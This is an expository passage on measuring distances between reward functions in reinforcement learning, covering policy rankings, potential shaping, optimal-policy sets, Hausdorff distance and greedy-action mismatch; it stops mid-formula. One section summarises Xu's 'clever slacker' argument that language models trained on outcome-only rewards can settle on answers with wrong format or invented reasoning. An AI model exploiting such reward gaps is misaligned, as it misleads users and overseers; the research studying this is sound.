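# Distances between reward functions based on optimal policies, policy returns and greedy actions

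## Reward functions, policies and the need for a distance

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains a program to collect as much reward as it can over time, so the designer uses the reward function to specify the task. This is easy in a board game, where a win earns one point and any other result earns nothing, but most tasks are harder. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, mention a robot that pushes a peg into a hole guided only by camera images. For a task like this, engineers usually have to learn the reward from data. They can infer it from demonstrations of the task (inverse reinforcement learning), from people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts, or from both.

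A learned reward function will rarely match the intended one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, however much data there is. Some differences between reward functions are harmless, and a distance between reward functions is an attempt to measure those that are not.

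On a benchmark the true reward is available, and one can compare the learned reward with it directly. Outside benchmarks it almost never is. For those cases Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. The builders of a benchmark can train a proxy reward on a large set of human data and measure other rewards against the proxy. Or one can compare learned rewards with one another and look for clusters, on the reasoning that a result which several methods reached is more likely to be right. (That reasoning is only as good as the independence of the methods. Ten methods that share one flawed data set may well share its flaw.)

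The older way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues give three objections: training takes a lot of computation, a bad result may be the fault of the training rather than the reward, and a good result may be luck. For example, suppose the user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A is closed off, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

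*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares its learned reward with the true one by how they rank whole trajectories, because training any policy in its environments is impractical. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies four methods that revise a reward over several rounds. The trained policies improved from round to round, but the rewards came no closer to the reference reward. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, their distance from it stayed at about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A policy that does well is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the intended reward.

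Testing a reward function on held-out data takes less computation than training a policy on it. However, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that such a test shows only that the reward is accurate on the data in the test set, and an agent that optimises the reward will move away from that data. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends using distances for offline evaluation whenever the true reward is available.

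### Markov decision processes

The formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). In a simple example, a robot is in a flat with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the other room. It starts in the hall and earns 1 for each step in which it stays in the kitchen and 0 for every other step.

An MDP has six parts. The first two are a set of states S (hall, kitchen) and a set of actions A (stay, move). A transition function τ gives the probability of each next state after each action; in the flat, every move succeeds. A starting distribution μ0 gives the probability of each first state, which here is always the hall. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, meaning each combination of state, action and next state. Finally, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, makes a reward that comes one step later worth γ times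 as much. "Environment" means all of these parts except the reward function.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. "Go to the kitchen and stay there" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin in each room". The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards from the start:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …]

The kitchen policy has a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while a policy that never leaves the hall has a return of 0. The value function V^π(s) is the return of policy π when it starts from state s. For the kitchen policy, it is 9 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen.

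The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the equation

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. For the robot in the hall, moving has a Q* of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and staying one step longer has a Q* of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest Q*, so in the hall it is to move. Both hall actions have an immediate reward of 0, which is why a glance at R would not have settled the matter.

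An optimal policy is one with the highest return under a given reward, which in the flat is the kitchen policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition: an optimal policy must take greedy actions in every state, including states it never visits. If the robot started in the kitchen, a policy that stayed there would collect the full 10, the highest return, whatever it would have done in the hall. It would meet the stricter definition only if it would also have left the hall. Gleave and colleagues require only the highest return, which is the definition used below.

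The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted expected number of times the policy makes each step. The kitchen policy moves from hall to kitchen once, at the start, which counts 1, and then stays in the kitchen forever, which counts 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The return is the sum of each count times the reward for that step, which here is 1 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 9. In general, J(π) is the dot product of the occupancy measure and the reward, both written as lists of numbers. The occupancy measure does not depend on the reward, so the return is linear in the reward, and most of the proofs about reward distances start from this decomposition.

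A pseudometric is a distance that is never negative, is zero from any object to itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Unlike a metric, it can also be zero between two different objects. For example, the difference in age between two people is a pseudometric, since two different people can be the same age. This property is useful for rewards because two rewards that differ only in harmless ways should have a distance of zero. By the triangle inequality, if a proxy is within 0.1 of the true reward, a learned reward can be at most 0.1 farther from the true reward than from the proxy.

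### Three changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

Every reward function ranks all policies by return. Two reward functions with the same ranking have the same best policies and also order the worse ones identically. Three changes to a reward function leave its ranking unchanged.

The simplest is positive scaling. Multiply every reward by 10 and every return grows tenfold, so the order stays the same.

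Potential shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts the same amount after discounting, and later terms cancel in the same way. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount.

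Shaping can change individual rewards a great deal. If the hall has a potential of 10 and the kitchen a potential of 0, moving to the kitchen now earns −10, waiting in the hall earns −1, going back to the hall earns 9, and staying in the kitchen still earns 1. The kitchen policy now has a return of −10 + 9 = −1, and the policy that never leaves the hall has a return of −10. Both returns have dropped by exactly 10, so the kitchen policy is still better, even though at first glance the new rewards seem to favor keeping out of the kitchen. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, with the same potential in all states.

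Next-state redistribution (S′-redistribution in the papers) changes rewards across next states while keeping their average for each state and action. Suppose the hall floor is slippery, so that a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping averages 0.8, as does a reward of 0 for arriving and 4 for slipping. The return is an expected value, so it is the same under both. Redistribution can also assign any reward to steps that cannot happen.

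Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some sequence of positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. The transition function and discount factor must stay fixed, but the starting distribution can vary, because rewards that give the same ranking for one such distribution do so for all of them.

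One direction is what the last few paragraphs showed. The other takes three steps.

1. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure. Two linear functions that put all policies in the same order can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so J1 = aJ2 + b with a > 0.
2. Scaling R2 by a takes care of the factor, and a suitable potential on the starting states takes care of the constant. What remains is a pair of rewards with identical returns for every policy.
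3. Average each reward over next states, which leaves one number for each state and action. The occupancy measures span all but |S| − 1 of the dimensions of this space, where |S| is the number of states, so there are |S| − 1 independent ways to alter the averaged reward without altering any return. The potentials that average zero over the starting states supply exactly |S| − 1 independent ways. The two sets coincide, and any difference that the averaging removed is next-state redistribution.

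In the flat, which has two states, the only such way is to keep the hall's potential at zero and vary the kitchen's.

The restriction to a fixed environment matters. If the floor becomes so slippery that half of all moves fail, the reward for arriving averages 0.5 and the reward for slipping averages 2, so the two may now rank policies differently. Scaling and shaping do not depend on the transition function, and Ng and colleagues showed that they are the only safe changes to a reward without further assumptions about the environment.

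That result concerns changes that must be safe for any starting reward. Two particular rewards can still rank policies the same way under every transition function without being related by scaling and shaping. For example, one reward might give 1 if a certain action leads to state X, 0.1 if it leads to state Y, and 0 for everything else in the process, while a second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.1. No combination of scaling and shaping turns one into the other, but both make that one action worth taking and differ only in how much it is worth, so they rank policies the same way whatever the transition function.

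### Why subtraction fails

The obvious distance between two reward functions, treated as lists of numbers, is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC* that this distance can be large between rewards that rank policies the same way and small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

For any reward R, the rewards R and 100R rank all policies the same way, but their L2 distance is 99 times the length of R, and replacing 100 with a larger factor can make it arbitrarily large. For a small ε > 0, the rewards εR and −εR rank policies in opposite order, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other (unless R gives all policies the same return). Yet their L2 distance is only 2ε times the length of R, which shrinks to zero as ε does.

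Dividing each reward by its length before subtracting corrects for scale, which is the problem in both examples, but not for shaping. After the division, R and 100R coincide, and εR and −εR are 2 apart, the largest possible distance. But the original reward in the flat and the version that subtracts 10 for moving to the kitchen stay far apart, even though they rank every policy identically. Over the four possible steps, their plain L2 distance is about 13.5. After the division it is 1.36, close to the 1.41 between two rewards at right angles, which have nothing in common.

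The choice of distance also affects how useful a theoretical result is. Hong and colleagues (2023) analyse how much error a wrong model of human behaviour causes in inverse reinforcement learning, and they measure the error in the learned reward by L2 distance. Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise this choice because a small L2 error does not guarantee that the learned reward ranks policies sensibly.

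### One choice and three candidates

In a simple example, an agent chooses once among three actions, a, b and c, and then the process ends. There are no future rewards to discount, so Q* is the immediate reward. A policy assigns a probability to each action, and its return is the average of the three rewards, weighted by those probabilities.

The true reward is R1 = (1, 0.99, 0), so a is best, b is almost as good and c is worthless. There are three learned rewards.

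| Candidate | Rewards for a, b, c | How it differs from R1 | L2 distance from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | (0.99, 1, 0) | flips the near tie between a and b | about 0.014 |
| R3 | (1, 0, 0.99) | right best action, the other two exchanged | about 1.40 |
| R4 | (10, 9.9, 0) | R1 times ten | about 12.66 |

L2 distance wrongly places R4 farthest from R1, almost nine hundred times as far away as R2, even though R4 is a scaled copy of R1 and ranks every policy exactly as R1 does.

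It is harder to say whether R2 or R3 is closer, because the answer depends on what one compares. R2 gets the best action wrong by a small margin, while R3 gets it right but is badly wrong about everything else. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which also treats one-step choices, orders its measures of error from weak ones, which require only the right best action, to strong ones, which require the whole pattern of numbers to match. Researchers have built distances that compare the policies that are optimal under each reward, the actions that are greedy under it, and the returns it gives to policies.

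## Comparing the sets of optimal policies

An engineer who uses a learned reward only to compute an optimal policy needs to know whether that policy is also optimal under the true reward. A reward can have several optimal policies, because an agent can take any of the actions tied for best, so the engineer has to compare the two rewards' sets of optimal policies.

Both sets come from Q*. Start with any guess at the Q* values, apply the equation for Q* again and again until the numbers settle, and list the greedy actions in each state. Any policy that chooses only from these lists is optimal, whatever probabilities it gives to the actions on them. Skalse and Abate note that the lists determine the set of such policies and vice versa. This is convenient, because the set is infinite as soon as one state has a tie, while the lists are short. (These are the optimal policies in the stricter sense,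 which also covers states that a policy never visits.)

### Four ways to compare two sets

The simplest comparison is to check whether the sets are equal. Skalse and Abate call two rewards equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. This equivalence defines a distance that is 0 between equivalent rewards and 1 between all others. The distance is a pseudometric, but it takes no values between 0 and 1.

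Another way to compare the sets is to check whether one contains the other. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) counts a robot as exactly aligned with a human if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the human's. The containment must hold in this direction because the robot may follow any policy that is optimal under its own reward. Containment is not symmetric, so it cannot serve as a pseudometric.

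The remaining two comparisons start from a distance d between single policies. The nearest-pair distance is the smallest distance between a member of one set and a member of the other. The Hausdorff distance depends on the worst-placed member instead. For each policy in set A, find the closest policy in set B, and keep the largest of these distances. Do the same from B to A, and take the larger result:

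D(A, B) = max{ sup over x in A of inf over y in B of d(x, y), sup over y in B of inf over x in A of d(x, y) }

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) gives this formula for sets of reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also compares sets of reward functions, but uses only the half from A to B. Applying the formula to sets of optimal policies and using the nearest-pair distance are both straightforward constructions, not established methods. The formula also covers containment as a special case, because A lies inside B exactly when the half from A to B is zero.

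The result depends on how one measures the distance between two policies. A common choice for probabilities is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Suppose one computes it in every state and keeps the largest value. Then the Hausdorff distance is always 0 or 1. If one reward has a greedy action in some state that the other reward lacks, a policy that always takes this action there is at distance 1 from every policy in the other set. The Hausdorff distance has then become the equal-or-not comparison again. (Averaging over states instead gives something close to the greedy-action mismatch, the subject of the next section.)

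Comparing occupancy measures gives finer values. Each policy's counts are multiplied by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, and the distance between two policies is the total variation between their scaled counts. In the flat, suppose a second reward gives 1 for every move and 0 for staying. Its optimal policy is to move back and forth forever. This policy and the one that is optimal for the original reward share only the move from hall to kitchen, which makes up 0.1 of the kitchen policy's discounted steps, so their distance is 0.9. This version also ignores what a policy would do in states it never reaches, so it gives the same answer under either definition of an optimal policy.

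This comparison can require a lot of computation. The policy farthest from the other set always chooses a single action in each state, but there can be many such policies. With 20 states and three tied actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion.

### What the comparison ignores

In the one-step example, an occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities, so both versions of d agree. The true reward is R1 = (1, 0.99, 0), and a is its only greedy action. Along with the three candidates, the table includes two rewards that have ties.

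| Learned reward | Greedy actions | Optimal set inside that of R1? | Nearest pair | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 = (0.99, 1, 0) | b | no | 1 | 1 |
| R3 = (1, 0, 0.99) | a | yes | 0 | 0 |
| R4 = (10, 9.9, 0) | a | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Tied: (1, 0, 1) | a, c | no | 0 | 1 |
| Constant: (0, 0, 0) | a, b, c | no | 0 | 1 |

All four comparisons handle R4 correctly, unlike subtraction. They also treat R3 as perfect, because the order of the non-optimal policies doesn't affect the result.

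The size of a loss does not affect this distance either. R2 and the reward (0, 0, 1) are both as far from R1 as possible, although an agent that optimizes R2 loses only 0.01 under R1, while one that optimizes (0, 0, 1) loses everything. To tell the two apart, an engineer has to measure the lost return, for which Gleave and colleagues derive a bound.

Skalse and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to learn a reward that ranks all policies correctly, not only the top ones. An agent that ends up at its second-best policy gets a return of 0.99 under R1 if it was trained on R1, but 0 if it was trained on R3.

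### Which changes preserve the optimal policies

Positive scaling and potential shaping are the only changes that Ng and colleagues found safe in every environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also traces some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that do not come from a potential. In the flat, for example, suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 each time the robot enters the kitchen. Going there and staying now returns 3 + 9 = 12, but walking in and out forever returns about 15.8. A potential-based bonus would also subtract about 3.3 each time the robot left.

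In a single, known environment far more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues characterise all of them. Call the old reward R1 and the new one R2. The greedy actions stay the same in every state if and only if one can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state such that

E[R2(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality exactly when a is greedy under R1. The proof is short.

1. Suppose such numbers exist. Then in each state the best action under R2 achieves exactly Ψ(s), which means that Ψ satisfies the equation for the optimal values under R2. That equation has only one solution, so Ψ(s) is the optimal value of s. The actions that achieve it are the greedy ones under R2, and by assumption they are the greedy actions under R1.
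2. Suppose instead that the greedy actions are the same under both rewards. Then the optimal values under R2 will do as Ψ.

A designer can therefore pick any new optimal values, adjust the rewards of the greedy actions to fit, and lower the reward of any other action as far as desired. For example, suppose waiting in the hall has a reward of −100 instead of 0. The robot should still go to the kitchen and stay there. But if a policy tosses a coin in the hall to decide between waiting and going to the kitchen, and then stays in the kitchen, its return falls from about 8.2 to about −83. The policy that walks back and forth still gets 0, so the change preserves the optimal policies but reverses the ranking of these two.

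Counting dimensions shows how much wider this class is. With each reward averaged over next states, the changes that preserve the ranking of policies have |S| + 1 dimensions, one for each state's potential and one for the scale. If every state has a single greedy action, the changes that preserve the optimal policies have all |S| × |A| dimensions, because small changes to any of the averaged rewards don't change the greedy actions. With ten states and five actions, the changes that preserve the optimal policies have 50 dimensions and those that preserve the ranking have 11.

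Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with one state and two actions, there are two reward functions that have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. With one state and two actions, knowing which action is better is enough to rank all mixtures of the two. They expect that such pairs of reward functions often rank policies very differently.

If only the highest return matters, even more changes to the reward leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward can then vary greatly in states that no optimal policy visits, as long as visiting them does not become worthwhile.

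All of this holds only within one environment. As we saw with the slippery hall, next-state redistribution can do harm when the transition probabilities change. A learned reward of 68 for arriving and −268 for slipping has the same average as the true one, 0.8, as long as moves succeed with probability 0.8. If half of all moves fail, it averages −100, and the robot will never leave the hall. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ, even slightly, next-state redistribution can give the learned reward any average in the new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that a change in the discount factor also breaks the guarantee, unless the agent's actions don't influence the next state.

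Brown and colleagues reach a much more hopeful result. They prove that a tester who observes the robot's entire optimal policy in just two specially built environments can verify its alignment, to within a chosen tolerance, in all environments with the same states and reward. The two results are compatible because Brown and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out next-state redistribution, and that the tester can build any environment, which few real testers can do.

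### Ties and the constant reward

A constant reward gives every policy the same return, so every policy is optimal. Its optimal set therefore contains the optimal set of any other reward. This makes the nearest-pair distance zero, along with the directed Hausdorff distance from the true reward's optimal set to the constant reward's. Under both measures, a constant reward matches the true reward perfectly, even though it contains no information about the task.

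An engineer can make this mistake without noticing, by checking only that a policy known to be good is optimal under the learned reward. The constant reward passes that check for every policy, which is why Brown and colleagues regard the check as necessary but not sufficient for alignment. (In inverse reinforcement learning, the rewards that pass are called a feasible reward set.) A reward can also pass for every policy without looking constant. For example, if the shaped reward for the flat, which subtracts 10 for moving to the kitchen, gave 0 instead of 1 for staying there, only the shaping terms would be left and every policy would have a return of −10.

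Partial ties cause the same problem. Actions a and c are both greedy under the reward (1, 0, 1). Its nearest-pair distance from R1 is zero because a is also greedy under R1, but an agent that follows it may choose c and get nothing under R1.

The nearest-pair distance also violates the triangle inequality. R1 and R2 are each at distance 0 from the constant reward but at distance 1 from each other. A reward function's small nearest-pair distance to a proxy therefore does not bound its distance to the true reward.

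Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring containment in the other direction: all policies optimal under the learned reward must be optimal under the true one. They test it without solving the robot's decision problem. Assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, and let F(s, a) be the discounted feature totals from taking action a in state s and then following the human's optimal policy. For every state, every greedy action a and every non-greedy action b under the human's reward, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

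w′ · (F(s, a) − F(s, b)) > 0.

The tester computes the differences once and can then check any robot against them. In the one-step example, the conditions require a to earn strictly more than either b or c. R3 and R4 pass, and R2 fails. The constant reward also fails because 0 is not greater than 0.

This test can reject an aligned robot when the true reward has ties. If the true reward is (1, 1, 0) and the robot's is (1, 0, 0), the robot will choose a, which is optimal. But the test also requires b to earn more than c under the robot's reward, where both earn 0, so the robot fails. The Hausdorff distance is just as strict here, because b is not optimal under the robot's reward. Such cases are probably rare. In Brown and colleagues' experiments on random grid worlds, tests that used the robot's weights or its preferences between trajectories classified every robot correctly. In a driving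 simulation, the best of the approximate tests they built from a simulated human's preferences were also fully accurate, and one needed only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy, which suggests that learning the human's reward is the harder part.

### How a tiny change can replace the optimal policy

R1 and R2 differ by only 0.01 in two places, but they have no optimal policy in common. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines more generally how a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the optimal policy.

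If no reward changes by more than ε, no Q* value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an error of ε at every step. With finitely many actions, a greedy action therefore stays greedy if its Q* value exceeds that of every other action by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). In the one-step example, no rewards follow the choice, so the threshold is 2ε. The Q* value of a exceeds that of b by 0.01, so changing each reward by less than 0.005 cannot reverse their order.

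Xu proves that the optimal policy changes discontinuously with the reward when actions are exactly tied for best. The proof first changes Q*, then finds the reward that produces the changed Q*. Suppose a1 and a2 tie in some state under R0, and the agent's tie-breaking rule picks a1.

1. Add ε to the Q* value of a2 in that state, and leave the values of the other tied actions there unchanged. Call the result Qε.
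2. Define a new reward by solving the equation for Q* backwards: Rε(s, a) = Qε(s, a) − γE[max Qε(s′, a′)]. By construction Qε satisfies the equation for Rε, and the equation has only one solution, so Qε is the true Q* of the new reward.
3. The first term of Rε has moved by at most ε and the second by at most γε. No reward has therefore changed by more than (1 + γ)ε, which shrinks to zero as ε does.
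4. For every positive ε, however small, a2 is now the only greedy action in that state. The policy has switched from a1 to a2, and making ε smaller does not bring it any closer to the old policy.

The flat has such a tie if the reward for waiting in the hall is 0.9 per step, because staying there forever then returns 9, the same as the kitchen policy. Suppose the robot stays in the hall, and we add ε = 0.001 to the Q* value of moving to the kitchen. The rewards that produce the new Q* values are 0.001 for moving to the kitchen (up from 0), 0.8991 for waiting in the hall (down from 0.9) and −0.0009 for leaving the kitchen (down from 0). Going to the kitchen is now the only optimal choice, and the new policy has no step in common with the old one.

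Breaking ties at random does not prevent jumps in the policy. If the agent chooses evenly among m tied actions and one of them then becomes the only optimal action, its action probabilities in that state change by (m − 1)/m in total variation, which is at least one half.

When the reward changes slightly, the set of optimal policies changes more predictably than any single policy chosen from it. Xu shows that a small change can remove actions from a tie but cannot make a clearly worse action greedy. For a small enough change, the new optimal set therefore lies inside the old one. The new reward then still counts as aligned under Brown and colleagues' containment test, with the old reward as the true one, but the Hausdorff distance between the two sets jumps from 0 to 1 if any action has dropped out of a tie.

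The jump also doesn't lower the return under the old reward. In the flat, both policies have a return of 9, so if that reward describes the task correctly, it doesn't matter which one the robot follows. The discontinuity is harmful only when the reward leaves out something important.

Xu argues that this is the normal situation for large language models. In his model of text generation, a state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the language model itself. Many continuations are equally good by the training reward, so ties should be common. If the reward measures only whether the final answer is correct, an answer in the wrong format or with invented reasoning can tie with a proper one. Xu proves that the trained policy is suboptimal under the full reward if, in some state it reaches, a tied action would have done better on the part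 missing from the training reward. He calls this the "clever slacker". According to Xu, a small bonus for the right format or a small penalty for length breaks the tie, and the behaviour changes abruptly to the new optimum rather than gradually.

The mathematics is sound, but it explains real systems less well than Xu suggests. The theorems are about exactly optimal policies, which training a language model does not produce. A learned reward also rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, although near ties have almost the same effect. Much of his evidence is a review of other groups' experiments, which fit the theory, but most were not designed to test it. He also reports his own perturbation experiments on training with several rewards.

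Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness in the policy, removes the discontinuity. Small changes in the reward then produce proportionally small changes in the policy, although the agent sometimes takes worse actions. In the one-step example, such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(R/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. With α = 0.1, the policies for R1 and R2 are only 0.05 apart in total variation, and those for R1 and R3 are 0.475 apart instead of 0. Comparing these smoothed policies therefore seems to fix two faults, but it makes the distance depend on the reward's scale again. Skalse and colleagues prove that such policies stay the same under potential shaping and next-state redistribution but not under scaling. R4, which is R1 times ten, is 0.206 from R1, about four times as far as R2.

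## Counting the states where greedy actions differ

Greedy-action mismatch is the weighted share of states in which two reward functions have different greedy actions. With a thousand equally weighted states, the mismatch is 0.001 if the actions differ in one state and 1 if they differ in all of them. A Hausdorff distance between the sets of optimal policies is 1 in both cases if it depends only on the worst state.

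1. Solve the equation for Q* under each reward, in the same environment.
2. In every state s, find the greedy action under each reward, a1(s) and a2(s).
3. Choose weights w(s) that add up to 1, and sum the weights of the states where a1(s) and a2(s) differ.

As a formula, with 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

M(R1, R2) = Σ w(s) · 1[a1(s) ≠ a2(s)]

The one-step example has a single state, so the weights don't matter. The mismatch with R1 is 1 for R2, which has a different greedy action, and 0 for R3 and R4.

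Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, use the same formula to measure how much a learning agent's greedy policy changes from one update to the next. For greedy policies, it equals the total variation distance between the two policies, averaged over states. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write each policy as a matrix with a row for every state and a column for every action. Their distance between two policies is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the matrix entries. They compare this to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists differ. If two deterministic policies choose different actions in k states, their matrices differ in 2k entries, so the distance is √(2k). The equal-weight mismatch is k divided by the number of states, so both measures rank pairs of policies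 in the same order.

With fixed weights and a fixed rule for ties, mismatch is a pseudometric. If the greedy actions for R1 and R3 differ in some state, the greedy action for R2 must differ from at least one of them there, so the triangle inequality holds.

### Immediate reward and long-run value

Step 1 takes the most computation, but comparing immediate rewards instead can give the wrong greedy action. Suppose that in the first state, "take" gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while "wait" gives 0 and leads to a second state, which gives 2 and ends the process. With γ = 0.9, Q* is 1 for taking and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for waiting, so the greedy action is to wait, even though taking has the higher immediate reward.

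If the second state has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0, waiting gives an immediate reward of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the second state gives 2 − 2 = 0, and taking still gives 1. Waiting now has the higher immediate reward, but Q* is still 1 for taking and 1.8 for waiting. A mismatch count based on immediate rewards would therefore include the first state, even though the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

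Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q* of every action in state s, so it cannot change which action comes out highest. The immediate choice flipped because 2 happens to be the optimal value of the second state. If the potential equals the optimal value in every state, the expected shaped reward of an action is its Q* minus the optimal value of the current state, and the two ways of choosing agree everywhere. (Finding that potential requires solving for the optimal values, so it saves no work.)

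Comparing immediate rewards can also miss a difference in optimal actions. If the second state gives a reward of 1 instead of 2, Q* for waiting drops to 0.9 and the agent should take instead of wait, but the immediate rewards in the first state are the same under both reward functions.

### Which states count

In the flat, the robot should go to the kitchen and stay there. Consider two learned rewards. One is the reward from the previous section that pays 1 for every move, whose greedy action is wrong only in the kitchen. The other pays 1 for staying in either room, so its greedy action is to stay in both, which is wrong only in the hall. Under either one the robot never stays in the kitchen after arriving there, and it loses the whole return of 9. The mismatch with the true reward depends heavily on the weights:

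| Weights | Learned reward pays for moving | Learned reward pays for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long-run visits of the kitchen policy | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted visits of the kitchen policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Discounted visits of the learned policy | 0.47 | 1 |

Weighting states equally doesn't require a policy, but the resulting mismatch depends on how the designer describes the environment. If the designer adds a kitchen lamp that can be on or off but is irrelevant to the task, the kitchen becomes two states. The first mismatch then rises to 0.67 and the second falls to 0.33.

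Weighting states by how often a policy visits them in the long run can miss a serious failure. The kitchen policy leaves the hall after one step and never returns, so the hall gets no weight, and a robot that never leaves the hall gets a perfect score. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) calls this weighting problematic for environments that are not ergodic, which roughly means that an agent can leave some states for good. The paper instead weights all states equally when it measures lost value.

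Discounted visits keep some weight on the hall, because the robot starts there. But the result depends on whose visits are used, and the values in the last two rows are very different. A mismatch weighted by only one policy's visits is also not symmetric, because swapping the two rewards changes the result. Using one fixed set of weights for all comparisons avoids this. Schaul and colleagues mostly use the states their agent met in training, which are convenient to use but change as training goes on.

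If the robot starts in the kitchen, it loses no return by optimizing the reward function that rewards staying, since it never enters the hall. The equal-weight mismatch is still 0.5, because equal weights count the hall as much as any other state, however rarely the robot goes there.

One argument for counting such states comes from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which points out that return is insensitive to improvements in unlikely states, even when an agent needs those improvements to become nearly optimal. The paper proposes a performance measure that weights states more evenly. It is about training, but the point also applies to learned rewards, since the wrong action in the hall does no harm until somebody puts the robot there. By contrast, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* averages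 its distances between value functions over visits, because this is more tractable than requiring closeness in every state and for every action.

### Ties and noisy estimates

The formula assumes one greedy action per state. When several actions tie, the engineer has to choose a rule for breaking the tie, and in the one-step example that rule alone can determine the result. In each column below, the true reward comes first and the learned one second.

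| Rule for ties | R1 and (1, 0, 1) | R1 and (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first tied action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the last tied action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split evenly, then use total variation | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Split the learned side evenly, count only choices that are not optimal under the true reward | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |

Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent break ties in any fixed way. This does no harm when studying lost return, but it makes the mismatch depend on the order in which the actions are listed, as the first two rows show. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) defines a policy that takes all optimal actions with equal probability, as in the third row. This keeps the distance symmetric but penalises a learned reward that makes only one of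 two equally good actions optimal.

The rule in the last row avoids that penalty but is not symmetric. It seems the best rule for judging a learned reward against a true one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) uses a similar rule, giving an answer 1 if an optimal demonstrator might have given it and 0 otherwise.

Ties are common in the environments that researchers use. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle catches a falling object, Schaul and colleagues report that the optimal policy has ties in most states. They say ties typically come from actions that have no effect, such as steering while falling, and from different routes to the same place, such as up-then-left and left-then-up. Because of such ties, two policies can differ in a large share of states and still have exactly the same value in all of them.

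In a large environment, the engineer must also estimate Q* with a neural network, and the greedy actions can change with each update to the network. Schaul and colleagues studied DQN, a standard method for estimating Q*, on Atari games. A single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states, whereas the median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that a change of that size would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when performance no longer changed, each update still switched the greedy action in about 5% of states, and most switches were not between equivalent actions.

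A mismatch of a few percent between two learned networks may therefore be noise. The mismatch between two networks trained on the same reward is a sensible baseline, and only larger mismatches are worth taking seriously.

### From mismatches to lost return

How much return does a given mismatch cost? Call the shortfall of an action the amount by which its Q* falls below the best Q* in the state, both under the true reward R1:

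g(s, a) = max Q1*(s, a′) − Q1*(s, a)

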